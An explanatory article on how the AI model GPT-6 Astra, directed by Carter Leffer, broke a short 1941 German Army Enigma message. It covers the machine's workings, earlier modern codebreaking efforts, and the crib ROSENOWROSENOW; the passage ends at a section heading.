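# How GPT-6 Astra solved an Enigma message of 1941

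## The Enigma machine, the message and the break in brief

On 14 and 15 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, found the key to a German Army radio message of 10 July 1941 that codebreakers had failed to read since 2005. The message is called MVUEH, after its five unenciphered opening letters, and its enciphered part has 82 letters. Carter Leffer had directed the model to the unsolved messages on Crypto Cellar Research, a website about historical ciphers, and then asked the site's owner to check the result. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) confirmed the solution and reported that a station with the callsign 2ny had sent the message to the quartermaster of the SS-Totenkopf Division, whose radio station logged it at 17:30 as incoming message 172. In the translation given by Leffer's case study, *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* (2026), the sender asks which route to march,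 adds "I am in Rosenow, Rosenow" and wants an answer by radio at once. The signature seems to be Waschbusch.

The message is mundane, but it was hard to break because of the cipher machine and the number of ways its operator could have set it that day.

### From key to lamp

Arthur Scherbius developed Enigma around the end of the First World War, and commercial models went on show in 1923. The German Army later adopted its own version, Enigma I. The machine had a keyboard of 26 letters with a panel of 26 lamps behind it. When the operator pressed a key, one lamp lit up, and someone wrote down the letter on it. The standard machine could not type out or transmit a message, according to PBS's *How the enigma works*. A radio operator sent the letters in Morse code, and a second Enigma at the other end turned them back into German.

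Pressing a key sends current first to the plugboard, a panel on the front of the machine with a socket for each letter. A cable between two sockets swaps those two letters, and a letter without a cable passes through unchanged. The current then goes through three wheels, which sit side by side on one axle. Each wheel has 26 contacts on each face, joined by 26 internal wires in a scrambled order, so current entering at one letter generally leaves at another. The reflector, at the far left, does not turn. Its 13 wires join 26 contacts in pairs and send the current back through the wheels by a different path, through the plugboard again, and on to a lamp. In an example from Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Technical Details of the Enigma Machine*, the A socket has no cable, so current from the A key goes straight through the plugboard to the wheels and reflector. It returns at S, where a cable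 joins S to D, and lights the D lamp.

The wirings of the wheels are public, so anyone can redo the steps on paper. Codes and Ciphers, a website by Tony Sale, the first curator of the museum at Bletchley Park, traces one keypress in *An example of the basic Enigma*. The plugboard is empty, wheels I, II and III stand in order from left to right, each at position A, and the operator presses G. The right-hand wheel turns G into C, the middle wheel turns C into D, and the left-hand wheel turns D into F. The reflector turns F into S. On the way back, the left-hand wheel leaves S unchanged, the middle wheel turns S into E, and the right-hand wheel turns E into P, so the P lamp lights. If a plugboard cable connected P and T, the same keypress would light T instead.

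If that were all, Enigma would be a poor cipher, since every G in a message would come out as P. But the right-hand wheel moves on by one place each time a key goes down, just before the current flows. With the same wiring and an empty plugboard, a second press of G lights X. A notch on the right-hand wheel makes the middle wheel take a step once in every 26 keypresses, and a notch on the middle wheel moves the left-hand wheel, far more rarely. Such a step is a turnover. (The likeness to a car's mileage counter is not quite exact. When the middle wheel pushes the left-hand wheel on, it also takes an extra step itself, so that in the example in Crypto Museum's *Enigma explained* the letters in the windows run ADQ, AER, BFS.)

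Each wheel also has a ring setting. The letters that the operator sees through a small window are on a ring around the wheel. The ring can turn relative to the wiring inside, and the ring setting fixes the offset between them. For example, when wheel I shows A in the window and its ring is in the neutral position, current that enters opposite A comes out opposite E. If the ring is set one place further on, with A still in the window, the current comes out opposite K. The notch is on the ring too, so the ring setting also determines the position of the wiring when the neighbouring wheel moves.

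### Why the machine runs backwards

The reflector makes enciphering and deciphering the same operation, which is Enigma's most convenient property, but it also causes one of the machine's worst weaknesses. In Sale's example, the current ran from G to the reflector's F contact, across to S, and out to P. If P is pressed with the wheels in the same position, the current follows that path in reverse and comes out at G. The 26 letters therefore form 13 swapped pairs at any given moment, in this case AU, BE, CJ, DO, FT, GP, HZ, IW, KN, LS, MR, QV and XY. The next keypress moves the wheels and changes the pairs. A receiver who sets up a machine exactly as the sender did and types in the enciphered letters sees the original text on the lamps. *The Principle of the Enigma*, on Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers website, notes a practical advantage of this design: the machine needs no switch between enciphering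 and deciphering, so a hurried operator can't forget to flip one.

In symbols, let σ stand for the plugboard, ω for the inward path through the three wheels and ρ for the reflector. The machine turns a letter x into

E(x) = σ⁻¹ω⁻¹ρωσ(x),

reading from right to left. The reflector swaps letters in pairs, so applying ρ twice changes nothing, and it follows that applying E twice changes nothing either. That is the reversibility. The formula also shows that no letter can ever become itself. For E(x) to equal x, the reflector would have to send the letter ωσ(x) back to itself, and no contact on the reflector has a wire to itself. A single wheel can leave a letter alone, as the left-hand wheel did with S; the whole machine cannot. For an eavesdropper this is a gift. Wherever an enciphered message has an R, the original letter was anything but R.

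### The daily key and its 159 quintillion possibilities

All the machines in a radio network had to share the same settings, which changed every day. The officers in charge worked from a printed sheet covering a month. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Enigma Message Procedures*, the sheet listed the wheel order for each date (which three of the five available wheels to use, and their order from left to right), the ring settings, and the pairs of letters to connect with plugboard cables. Together, these made up the daily key. The number of possible daily keys is the product of the number of options for each item.

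| Part of the daily key | Calculation | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel order | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| Ring settings | 26 × 26 × 26 | 17,576 |
| Plugboard with ten cables | 26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| All daily keys | product of the three | 158,962,555,217,826,360,000 |

That product is the "159 quintillion" of Leffer's case study. The plugboard line counts the ways to place the cables. One cable can join any of 26 sockets to any of the other 25, and a cable from A to B does the same as a cable from B to A, so there are 26 × 25 ÷ 2 = 325 ways to place it. A second cable has 24 sockets available for one end and 23 for the other. The order in which the two cables are placed doesn't matter, so there are 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 ÷ (2 × 2²) = 44,850 ways to place both. The Germans used ten cables, which leave six letters unplugged and can be placed in about 151 trillion ways. Miller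 (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a history booklet from the US National Security Agency, calculated that eleven cables would have given more, about 206 trillion, and that the number falls after that. Crypto Cellar Research's *Enigma Timeline* dates the change from six cables to ten to 1 January 1939, whereas Miller puts the general standard of ten only in 1941. The difference doesn't affect the count for a message of July 1941.

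A larger figure, about 10²³, is also quoted. Miller reached it by counting every state in which the machine could begin a message: the 60 wheel orders, 17,576 starting positions of the wheels, the plugboard settings, and 676 positions for the notches on the right-hand and middle wheels. (The left-hand notch has no effect, because there is no wheel beyond it to move.) The figure of 159 quintillion counts only daily keys. Many popular accounts get the same number by counting starting positions instead of ring settings, because there are 17,576 of each. For MVUEH the count of daily keys is the natural one, because the message came with a header, from which anyone with the daily key can work out the starting position.

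At a billion keys a second, a computer would need about 5,000 years to try all 159 quintillion. But the number of keys overstates the machine's security. Nearly all of it comes from the plugboard, whose cables stay in place for the whole message while the wheels turn. Crypto Museum therefore rates the plugboard as little more than a fixed substitution of one letter for another. Without the plugboard, 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings remain, which a modern computer can try quickly. A codebreaker who can test the wheels without trying the plugboards one by one avoids most of the search.

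### The header: GTA, KCI and RWD

The sender chose a new starting position of the wheels for each message, since the daily key did not set one, and had to pass it to the receiver without giving it away. If all the day's messages had started at the same position, an eavesdropper could have written them out one under another, and all the letters in a column would have been enciphered with the same substitution.

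From 1 May 1940 the Army did this as follows. The operator sets up the daily key, picks any three letters, and turns the wheels until those letters show in the windows. The example in the German instructions, which survive in translation on Tony Sale's Codes and Ciphers, is WEP. The operator then picks another three letters, XFR, as the real starting position and types them once, and the lamps give HFI. Both WEP and HFI go into the heading of the message. Finally the operator turns the wheels to XFR and enciphers the text. The instructions forbade words, alphabetical sequences, runs along the keyboard and the same letter three times over, but operators did not always follow these rules. Sullivan and Weierud (2005), in *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, found messages from 22 August 1941 that started at WAS, WER and QWE.

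The heading of MVUEH contains GTA and KCI. A receiver with the right daily key turned the wheels to GTA and typed KCI, and the lamps showed RWD. Since the machine is reversible, the sender must have typed RWD at GTA and read off KCI. The receiver then set the wheels to RWD and began decrypting the message itself. Anyone could hear GTA and KCI over the air, but they were of little use without the daily key, since a different wheel order, ring setting or set of cables would generally turn KCI into three letters other than RWD.

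The group MVUEH identified the key sheet for the receiver. It consisted of two letters of padding and a three-letter group from the sheet, and the operator sent it unenciphered. Crypto Cellar Research's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (2026) therefore gives two lengths for the message, 87 letters in total and 82 letters of ciphertext.

### Cribs and the Bombe

Enigma had no keys for spaces, numerals or full stops, so operators used conventions. They wrote Q for CH and X for the end of a sentence. They also commonly sent place names twice, which is why the translation has "Rosenow, Rosenow". These habits helped codebreakers guess words or phrases in the original text of an enciphered message. Such a guess is called a crib.

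Sullivan and Weierud give an example from the same body of traffic. In the messages of August 1941 that they had already read, the signature XROEMEINSBERTA, "Roman one Berta", had turned up eleven times. It stands for Ib, the quartermaster's section. They tried it against the last 14 letters of a message from 25 August that they could not read:

```
Cipher  V A W Z J D Y J X D A U Y R
Crib    X R O E M E I N S B E R T A
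```

No column contains the same letter twice, so the guess was possible. A single match would have ruled it out. A 14-letter crib placed against random letters passes this test with a probability of (25/26)¹⁴, or about 58 per cent, so the test rules out about four in ten positions on average before any further work.

A Bombe does that work. It is a machine (or today a program) that tests which Enigma settings are consistent with a crib by looking for contradictions. Suppose a crib pairs A with R at one place in the message, R with T at another, and T with A at a third. Assume some wheel order and position, and a plugboard cable joining A to H. At the first place the wheels and reflector carry H to, say, M, so a cable must join R to M. At the second they carry M to C, so a cable must join T to C. At the third they carry C to K, so a cable must join A to K. But A can take only one cable, which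 already goes to H, so the assumption is false. If every other possible partner for A also fails, and so does leaving A unplugged, that setting of the wheels is impossible and the Bombe moves on to the next.

A codebreaker doesn't have to try the 151 trillion plugboards one at a time, because the cables can be deduced from the crib. Wrong settings sometimes survive by chance, especially when the crib is short or its letters link up poorly. The signature from August 1941 was a weak crib of this kind. Sullivan and Weierud ran it through a software Bombe, got 3,600 candidate settings, and needed a second program to find the right one.

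The methods are old. In Poland in 1932, Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German Army's machine with the help of key settings that the French had supplied. He, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski developed ways to find the changing keys, and the Polish team shared these with the British and French in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman helped to develop the British Bombe, and the first one entered service in March 1940. Welchman later improved Turing's design by using the fact that a cable that turns A into H also turns H into A.

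### GPT-6 Astra

The Bombe that found the key to MVUEH was a program written by GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. Such models learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, eleven days before the work on MVUEH began, first to a limited group of organisations (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) and a day later to paying customers on the Business and Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Some press reports combined the model's name with that of OpenAI's chat application, as in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* (Tyson, 2026), but they refer to the same model.

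A simple chatbot answers one question at a time. A model that works as an agent gets a goal and a set of tools. It issues an instruction, perhaps to open a web page or to save and run a program. The software around the model carries out the instruction and returns the result, which may be the text of the page, a column of numbers or an error message. The model uses that result to choose its next instruction, and the process repeats until the model reaches the goal or gives up, or somebody stops it. The model can therefore correct a faulty program without anyone typing in between.

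OpenAI built Astra with such work in mind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described a model that operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of two days' work soon exceeds that limit. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session for results it can no longer see.

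Codebreaking suits this arrangement because a language model can write a program to step through a million wheel settings, which it could not usefully do in the text of an answer. According to Weierud, Astra wrote an Enigma simulator and a Bombe in Python and C++ before it began the search that produced the key.

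## Why the message stayed unread from 2005 to 2026

MVUEH belongs to a collection of more than 500 German radio messages from June to October 1941, during the invasion of the Soviet Union, and from April 1945. Radio operators wrote them in pencil on printed forms. Nobody knows how the forms later reached Waldemar Werther, a German Air Force officer who had worked on Russian ciphers during the war. Weierud and Geoff Sullivan, a programmer who builds cipher machine simulators, rule out official Air Force channels because the messages come from SS units. After Werther died in the late 1980s, his widow passed the papers to Michael van der Meulen, who researches German cipher history. In February 2001, Weierud received copies of some of the papers and began sharing his transcriptions with Sullivan.

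The work was slow, partly because Sullivan and Weierud had only photocopies, often dark and low in contrast, and each operator had his own handwriting. Crypto Cellar Research's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers* explains that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park generally knew where a signal came from and could sometimes guess its contents. Sullivan and Weierud knew nothing about the contents, so at first they had no cribs. They needed a ciphertext-only attack, which searches for the key using only the enciphered letters and the statistics of the language.

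### Eighty-five years old, unsolved for about twenty

According to the headline of Tyson's article, the 85-year-old message had gone unsolved since it appeared online in 2005. There is no sign that anyone tried to read it for most of those 85 years.

Bletchley Park probably never decrypted the 1941 messages. Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, suggest that the messages used the Army's eastern supply key, which Bletchley Park called Kite and first broke on 2 January 1942. The inference is weaker for MVUEH, because its key differed from the one used for the rest of that day's traffic. The first known attempt on any part of the collection came in 1996, according to *Modern breaking of Enigma ciphertexts*, a history of the project on Weierud's blog, CryptoCellar Tales. The codebreaker James Gillogly obtained copies of some of the messages that January and started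 to transcribe them, but Weierud never heard of any success. Whether MVUEH was among the copies is unknown.

When Sullivan and Weierud published their first results in July 2005, they had not yet transcribed or tried to break a batch of 50 messages from July 1941, which included MVUEH. They put the messages online and then attacked some of them, and outsiders joined in. By the end of May 2006, Jean-Francois Bouchaudy had solved two from 6 July, according to Crypto Cellar Research's *Codebreaker's Honours Roll* (2017). "Unsolved since 2005" therefore means about two decades of occasional attempts by a few skilled enthusiasts.

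Modern codebreakers had solved thousands of original Enigma messages, according to ScienceBlogs' *An unsolved Enigma message from the Second World War* (2019), but MVUEH was among those still unsolved.

### Finding a key without a crib

Gillogly had published the basic method in 1995. His program left the plugboard empty and tried the million or so wheel settings that remain. For each one it decrypted the message and measured how far the result was from a random string of letters. The measure was the index of coincidence, which is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. For a text of N letters that contains a As, b Bs and so on up to z Zs, it is

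IC = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1) + … + z(z − 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)].

Random letters have an index of coincidence of about 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Ordinary German has 7.6 per cent, and the Army messages in the collection average about 6.1. The index is useful against Enigma because it stays the same if one letter consistently replaces another. With the right wheels and the wrong plugboard, part of the output is German with its letters swapped in this way, so no word is legible but the index is slightly higher than chance would produce.

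Gillogly took the best candidates, adjusted their ring settings and then looked for the plugboard cables. With ten cables, this worked only on a message of 1,463 letters, while German regulations limited messages to 250 letters.

Sullivan and Weierud searched for the cables at every wheel setting, before knowing whether the setting was any good. They also varied the ring setting of the right-hand wheel, which made 60 × 26⁴ = 27,418,560 settings in total. At each one, the program connects two letters, decrypts the message and compares the new score with the previous one. If the score rises, the program keeps the cable. Otherwise it removes the cable and tries another pair. Codebreakers call this hill climbing. There are 325 pairs to try, and since a letter may already have a cable that has to move, one pass takes more than 600 trial decryptions.

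The index of coincidence was best at finding the first four cables. For the others, the program counted three-letter sequences that are common in German. Statistics from standard German worked poorly because of the operators' spelling conventions. For example, operators wrote Q for CH, so AQT (*acht*, "eight") is frequent in Enigma messages but normally absent from German. Sullivan and Weierud therefore compiled their statistics from messages that they or others had already decrypted, and the method improved as the number of these messages grew.

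Their first success came on 17 March 2003, with a message of 214 letters in which the SS-Totenkopf Division complained that two other divisions were blocking its quarters. They later reran the search at the correct wheel setting to see how it progressed. After about 500 trial decryptions, the program had four of the ten cables correct. It found the cable for E, the most common letter, only at trial 785, and had all ten at trial 892.

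With two passes at each setting, one for each kind of score, the program solved between 20 and 50 per cent of messages of suitable length. A third pass raised this to around 75 per cent. One solution gave the key for the whole day, so with three or more messages from the same day, the success rate for that day was nearly 100 per cent. By the time of the 2005 paper, the researchers had broken all the traffic of April 1945. But they preferred messages of about 180 letters, and the shortest they had broken by this method had 78.

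### What goes wrong in a short message

Olaf Ostwald, a microwave engineer in Munich, had solved many of the messages Sullivan and Weierud posted, and in 2011 they gave him access to all the scanned forms. He concentrated on the short messages. About 30 per cent of the 1941 messages have fewer than 80 letters.

Below a certain length, no method can work, because several keys turn the same cipher letters into plausible German and nothing shows which is right. Claude Shannon estimated this length, called the unicity distance, by dividing the information needed to pick out one key by the redundancy of each letter of text. Ostwald and Weierud put these at about 72 bits and 3.1 bits, which gives 72 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 23 letters. MVUEH has 82 letters, well above this limit, so it contained enough information to determine the key.

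In practice the trouble starts earlier, because hill climbing depends on recognising a key that is only partly right. Ostwald and Weierud worked out that with the correct wheel setting and an empty plugboard, on average about 10 per cent of the letters come out right and another 19 per cent come out under a consistent swap. The other 71 per cent are useless. In a message of 82 letters, that leaves about eight correct letters. A wrong setting can easily produce eight "correct" letters by chance, and there are 27 million settings at which this could happen.

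Some German plaintexts are hard to distinguish statistically from random text. A 69-letter message of 14 September 1941 reads like normal Army German, yet its index of coincidence is only 4.9 per cent, and random strings of that length quite often reach 4.6. Ostwald and Weierud concluded that there is no reliable test for the first few plugboard cables in messages under about 80 letters. Their program instead tries every possible cable for a few frequent letters and starts a separate hill climb from each. One version covers E, N, R, X, S and I, which takes 136 starting points per wheel setting.

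Ostwald's program broke CFYZR, a message of 72 letters and the only one known from 14 July 1941, in less than five days on a single desktop computer. In tests it also recovered messages of 32 and 36 letters whose keys he already knew, but others of 69 and 76 letters were extremely hard to break. A method published by 2017 could therefore read messages shorter than MVUEH, though not reliably, so length alone cannot explain why MVUEH stayed unread.

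### SIPVX and the third key of the day

Sullivan and Weierud recovered the key of 10 July 1941 from other traffic. It decrypted most of the messages that the quartermaster's station logged that day, but not numbers 172 and 173, MVUEH and SIPVX. A note on the two messages in Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Keys* suggests that they came from a different radio network with its own key.

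Alex Shovkoplyas solved SIPVX on 9 June 2017. He had been working through the collection that spring and had already produced the first solution of a message from August 1941. The key he found was half familiar:

| | Daily key of 10 July 1941 | Key of SIPVX |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, left to right | V, II, I | V, II, I |
| Ring settings | JQH | MRP |
| Plugboard | AS BG CK DZ IO LR MP QT UW VY | AG BJ CP DS ER FQ HV IU KT LW |

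The wheels are the same, but all three ring settings differ and the plugboards do not share a single cable. (Weierud's account of 2026 gives the wheel order as 512, where the key list has 521. The list must be right. It records that SIPVX started at HEN and finished at IJD after 94 letters, and the wheels do arrive at IJD in the order V, II, I. In the order V, I, II they would stop at HHD.)

The new key was an obvious one to try on MVUEH, the message just before SIPVX in the log, but it did not work. When a header contains an error, solvers normally keep the wheel order, ring settings and plugboard and try all 17,576 starting positions. That could not work here either, because MVUEH had a third key, with the wheels II, V and III and its own ring settings and plugboard cables. The solution of SIPVX also made the wrong wheel order, V, II, I, the natural first guess for MVUEH, because both known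 keys of the day now used it.

A separate key also made the wheel order harder to narrow down. The German authorities did not put a wheel in the same place on two consecutive days, and they seldom repeated a wheel order within a month. When Ostwald attacked CFYZR, he knew the keys for the previous day and eight other days in July, so he could cut the 60 wheel orders to 24. For a message from an unknown network, nobody could be sure that the keys from neighbouring days ruled out any wheel orders.

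### Errors in the copy

After the break, Weierud found that the transcription of MVUEH from its message form contained several errors. Such errors are common in the collection. According to Ostwald and Weierud, about a third of the messages have at most two wrong letters, but in many the errors affect 5 to 20 per cent of the text, and in some up to 30 per cent.

A wrong cipher letter garbles only one letter of the decrypted text, because an Enigma's wheels move the same way whatever letter the operator types. But a program that scores three-letter sequences loses up to three of them for each error, and a short message has few to spare. A missing letter is far worse, because every later letter is decrypted with the wheels one position behind and comes out as nonsense. For example, a message of 16 September 1941 lacked its 41st letter and stayed unread until Dan Girard solved it in 2007.

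In the summer of 2026, a second copy of ALQFI, a then-unbroken message of 28 August 1941, showed how bad a copy can be. Weierud found it in the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive, among messages from another radio station of the SS-Totenkopf Division. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* prints both copies, which differ in 22 places in the first 50 letters of ciphertext. The message was broken with the new copy on 14 July 2026. Breaking it from the old copy had been close to hopeless, and more computing would not have changed that.

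The second copy of MVUEH comes from the same station's outgoing messages and differs from the first in some places. Until that summer, solvers had no other copy to compare with the received one.

### The left-hand wheel moves at letter 72

Weierud names another obstacle, a turnover of the left-hand wheel during the message. Such a turnover happens only about once every 650 letters. Ostwald and Weierud estimate that roughly one in ten messages of 80 letters or fewer contains one.

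The published settings show where it falls. *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* gives the wheel order as II, V, III from left to right and the starting position as RWD. Wheel III, on the right, moves the middle wheel when it steps from V to W. Wheel V, in the middle, moves the left wheel when it steps from Z to A. The wheels move before each letter is enciphered, so the first letter is enciphered at RWE, the second at RWF, and so on.

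| Letter of the message | Windows | Wheels that have just moved |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | R W V | right |
| 19 | R X W | right and middle |
| 45 | R Y W | right and middle |
| 71 | R Z W | right and middle |
| 72 | S A X | all three |
| 82 | S A H | right |

At letter 71 the right-hand wheel moves the middle wheel to Z, where the middle wheel's notch takes effect. At the next keypress the middle wheel takes an extra step to A and moves the left-hand wheel from R to S. A search that assumes the left-hand wheel stays still therefore uses the wrong wheel positions for the last 11 letters, from 72 to 82.

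Searches usually assumed that the left-hand wheel did not move during a message. Sullivan and Weierud chose not to handle such a movement, and Ostwald and Weierud ignored it for short messages because it is rare. To allow for every possible turnover, they would also have had to try all 26 ring settings of the middle wheel, which raises the number of wheel settings from 27 million to 713 million. A search that ignores the movement decrypts this message as 71 letters of German followed by 11 of gibberish, even if it finds the right wheels and the right ten cables. Those 11 letters also add noise to every score during the hill climb, which starts with only about seven correct letters among the other 71.

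Bad luck was partly to blame. With this right-hand wheel, only four of the 26 possible starting letters for the middle wheel bring a left-hand turnover within 82 letters, and the operator picked one of them. If he had chosen RXD instead of RWD, the turnover would have come at letter 46 and spoiled almost half the message. SIPVX also had a turnover, but it did no harm because the middle wheel started at E, the turnover letter of wheel II. The left-hand wheel therefore moved on the first keypress and then stood still for all 94 letters.

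A turnover so close to the end should not have prevented a break by itself. Ostwald and Weierud make this point in general, and one of their cases is very similar. When they could not break a long message of 18 July 1941, they suspected a turnover and cut the text into two overlapping halves. The first half, of 90 letters, broke easily, although the left-hand wheel had moved at letter 81 and garbled the end. In MVUEH, however, the turnover spoiled 13 per cent of a shorter text that also had copying errors, and cutting it in two would have left 41 letters in each half. Weierud says only that the errors and the turnover may have prevented an earlier break, and no published test separates their effects.

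### Was Enigma not supposed to be easy?

In May 2025, sixteen months before the break, Sherrer (2025) reported in *WWII Enigma Code 'Would Not Remotely Be a Match For' Modern AI* that Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, thought Enigma would not stand up to modern computing and statistics. He thought a model like ChatGPT could easily recreate the logic of the Bombe, and modern computers would then break the code very quickly. Mustafa A. Mustafa of the University of Manchester agreed that breaking Enigma today would be much less impressive than it was during the war.

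For years, a hobbyist with a laptop could have read the traffic of any Enigma network that sent dozens of full-length messages a day. With the repeated word SIEGFRIED as a crib, Ostwald and Weierud's software Bombe finds all ten plugboard cables of the 2003 message within seconds. Without a crib, their program needs about ten minutes per wheel order on one processor core, or ten hours for all 60.

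Nobody had a good crib for MVUEH before 2017. The text of SIPVX then provided the words that eventually worked as one, but Weierud's account mentions no attempt to use them on MVUEH before Astra's. The methods that had broken nearly all the other messages had failed on MVUEH, and it had its own key, so breaking the rest of the day's traffic did not help.

Amateurs probably had enough computing power to search for the key. CFYZR took 28 hours per wheel order on each of the four cores of Ostwald's computer, and at that speed a search through all 60 wheel orders takes about two and a half weeks. But such a search could try the correct wheels without recognising them, because the letters it worked on were few and partly wrong. Wooldridge's forecast was more accurate on this point than it may seem, since a Bombe written by an AI model eventually found the key.

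Faster searching may never break some of the other messages. On 27 July 2026 Crypto Cellar Research still listed 14 unbroken messages from 1941, three of which may not be Enigma. The shortest, LXACA of 5 July, has 20 letters of ciphertext, which is below the unicity distance. Without a crib or the daily key, even a search of every setting could not identify the true plaintext among the readable results.

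## How the model chose the message and found its key

Leffer did not tell GPT-6 Astra which message to attack. He pointed it at the unbroken messages on Crypto Cellar Research, and it began by comparing them. Seven weeks earlier, on 27 July 2026, Crypto Cellar Research had listed ten of them from June and July 1941:

| Date | Message | Letters of ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | EHSTQ | 52 |
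| 28 June | RXPSB | 99 |
| 3 July | KLJBO | 50 |
| 5 July | LXACA | 20 |
| 9 July | WEUWY | 48 |
| 10 July | MVUEH | 82 |
| 11 July | AWTZK | 49 |
| 11 July | ZNLZT | 69 |
| 20 July | JBIYH | 55 |
| 31 July | FMNGI | 58 |

According to *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, the model chose MVUEH because it offered several kinds of evidence to test against one another: a second copy, a recorded header, keys already recovered from nearby traffic, and a related message that Shovkoplyas had solved in 2017. Length was not the reason, although only RXPSB has more letters, and Crypto Cellar Research's transcription of RXPSB has two gaps.

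None of these features was rare by itself. EHSTQ and RXPSB also have headers. FMNGI seems to have survived in two copies, since Weierud gives two message numbers for it in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026). WEUWY carries a note that it is the same as message 140. The case for MVUEH was that it combined these features and was longer than most of the other messages.

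A codebreaker who has the header can test a daily key without trying all 17,576 starting positions. The second copy could expose errors in the first. The recovered keys were worth trying unchanged.

The related message was probably the strongest reason for the choice. Crypto Cellar Research already suspected that SIPVX and MVUEH came from the same separate network, and Weierud reports that Astra soon suspected a connection between the two texts too. The site gave good grounds for that suspicion, but Astra needed a second idea to turn it into an attack.

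### Two versions of the same 82 letters

Astra needed the right enciphered letters before it could test any settings, and the two copies of MVUEH differ slightly. The sender prepared the message at 12:20, and the quartermaster's station received it at 17:30. The transcription of the received copy had been on Crypto Cellar Research since 2005. The outgoing copy, NF 88/61, belongs to the collection that turned up in the German federal archive in July 2026. According to Crypto Cellar Research, NF stands for *Nachschubführer*, the logistics command of the SS-Totenkopf Division, and the forms in that collection are copies of messages that the command's station sent.

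Astra had an image of the outgoing form, written faintly in pencil on squared paper, but only a typed transcription of the received copy. Weierud quotes a log in which Astra noted that it had not located an image of the original. It therefore had to rely on someone else's reading of the received copy.

The two versions had also picked up their errors in different ways. Someone on the sending side copied the letters from the lamps onto the outgoing form, so it has no mistakes from the radio link, but the writing has faded. The letters of the received copy were sent by radio in Morse code, written down in pencil by an operator, and transcribed in modern times. Crypto Cellar Research acknowledges errors in the transcription, because the handwriting was so hard to read, as well as errors by the radio operators. A letter is therefore probably right if both versions agree on it, and the codebreaker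 can concentrate on checking the letters where they differ.

*How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* points out that a single wrong letter can make a promising key look false. A Bombe uses only the letters under the crib, so errors elsewhere do not affect it, but an error under the crib can produce a false contradiction and make the Bombe reject the correct setting.

A codebreaker with one bad copy could guess the right words, put them in the right place, and still miss the key. If 5 per cent of the letters in a copy are wrong, and the errors fall at random, the chance that all 14 letters under a 14-letter crib are right is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 per cent. If 20 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 4 per cent. Both error rates occur in the collection.

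Astra compared the doubtful characters as part of its work, according to Life.ru's *ИИ за 10 часов взломал немецкий шифр «Энигмы»* (2026), a Russian news report. The resulting reconstruction of the ciphertext does not fully match either copy. Leffer's site underlines uncertain letters in gold to distinguish them from mistakes by the machine. (Life.ru and other press reports spell his name Leffen, as does the X account that Life.ru credits for a photograph.)

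The key makes it easier to settle letters on which the copies differ. Suppose one copy has F where the other has E, and the German sentence needs an N there. If the recovered key turns N into F at that position, F is the right reading. Because the key was used to choose that letter, the letter cannot also count as evidence for the key. This is a reason to keep the uncertain letters marked even after the message is readable.

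### The keys and searches that failed

The obvious first step was to try the two keys that codebreakers had already recovered for 10 July. Neither worked, according to IT之家's *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. Anyone with an Enigma simulator can repeat the test, because Crypto Cellar Research prints both keys in full. Set up the machine with each key, turn the wheels to GTA and type KCI:

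| Daily key | KCI becomes |
|---|---|
| Main key of 10 July | USU |
| Key of SIPVX | SED |
| Key of MVUEH | RWD |

This table doesn't show that RWD is right, because the operator could have picked almost any three letters, including USU or SED. The codebreaker can tell only by turning the wheels to each set of letters and typing in the message, which comes out as German with the key of MVUEH and as nonsense with the two older keys.

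The habits of the other operators would have been no help either. On the main network that day, operators started messages at ERT, WER, GHJ and VBN, all runs of neighbouring keys on the Enigma keyboard. A codebreaker who knew this might have looked for a daily key that turned KCI into a similar run, but RWD is not one, and neither is HEN, the starting position of SIPVX. Whoever enciphered these two messages followed the rules better than the main network's operators, at least in this respect.

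IT之家 reports that automated searches also produced nothing useful. Weierud writes that Astra tried many approaches before it concentrated on a crib. Neither account lists the approaches or gives the time spent on each. The automated searches may have been ciphertext-only attacks of the kind that Sullivan, Weierud and Ostwald had developed.

The 82-letter message was too short for reliable language scoring, so the search needed information from outside the message. *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* concludes that more brute force alone was not a useful plan.

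### ROSENOW, twice

The text of SIPVX contains the place name Rosenow twice in a row, and Astra guessed that MVUEH might contain the same pair. Written without a space, the pair forms the 14-letter crib ROSENOWROSENOW.

There were good reasons for the guess. The two messages arrived at the same station on the same day, with consecutive numbers, and both seemed to come from a network that did not use the main key. A unit that had given its position in one message might well give it in the next, and Army operators commonly sent place names twice to protect them against errors. But the crib could have failed if the sender of MVUEH had put an X between the two copies of the place name. The operator did this in ALQFI, a message of 28 August 1941 from the same logistics command, writing STARAJA RUSSA X STARAJA RUSSA. In MVUEH, an X would have put the second ROSENOW one place later than the crib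 assumed, leaving half of the crib's letters in the wrong columns.

Some of the other phrases in SIPVX would have failed as cribs. The two texts turned out to be almost identical, but the operator of MVUEH left the I out of *Bitte* ("please") and sent BTTE. IT之家 also reports that one letter of the signature, Waschbusch, is wrong. A crib made from either word, correctly spelled, would have led a Bombe to reject the true key. So would the whole text of SIPVX, placed against MVUEH from the first letter, because every letter of the crib after the missing I would have been one place too late. The doubled place name was short enough to avoid these errors, and Astra could try it at any position.

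### How far the no-letter-to-itself rule goes

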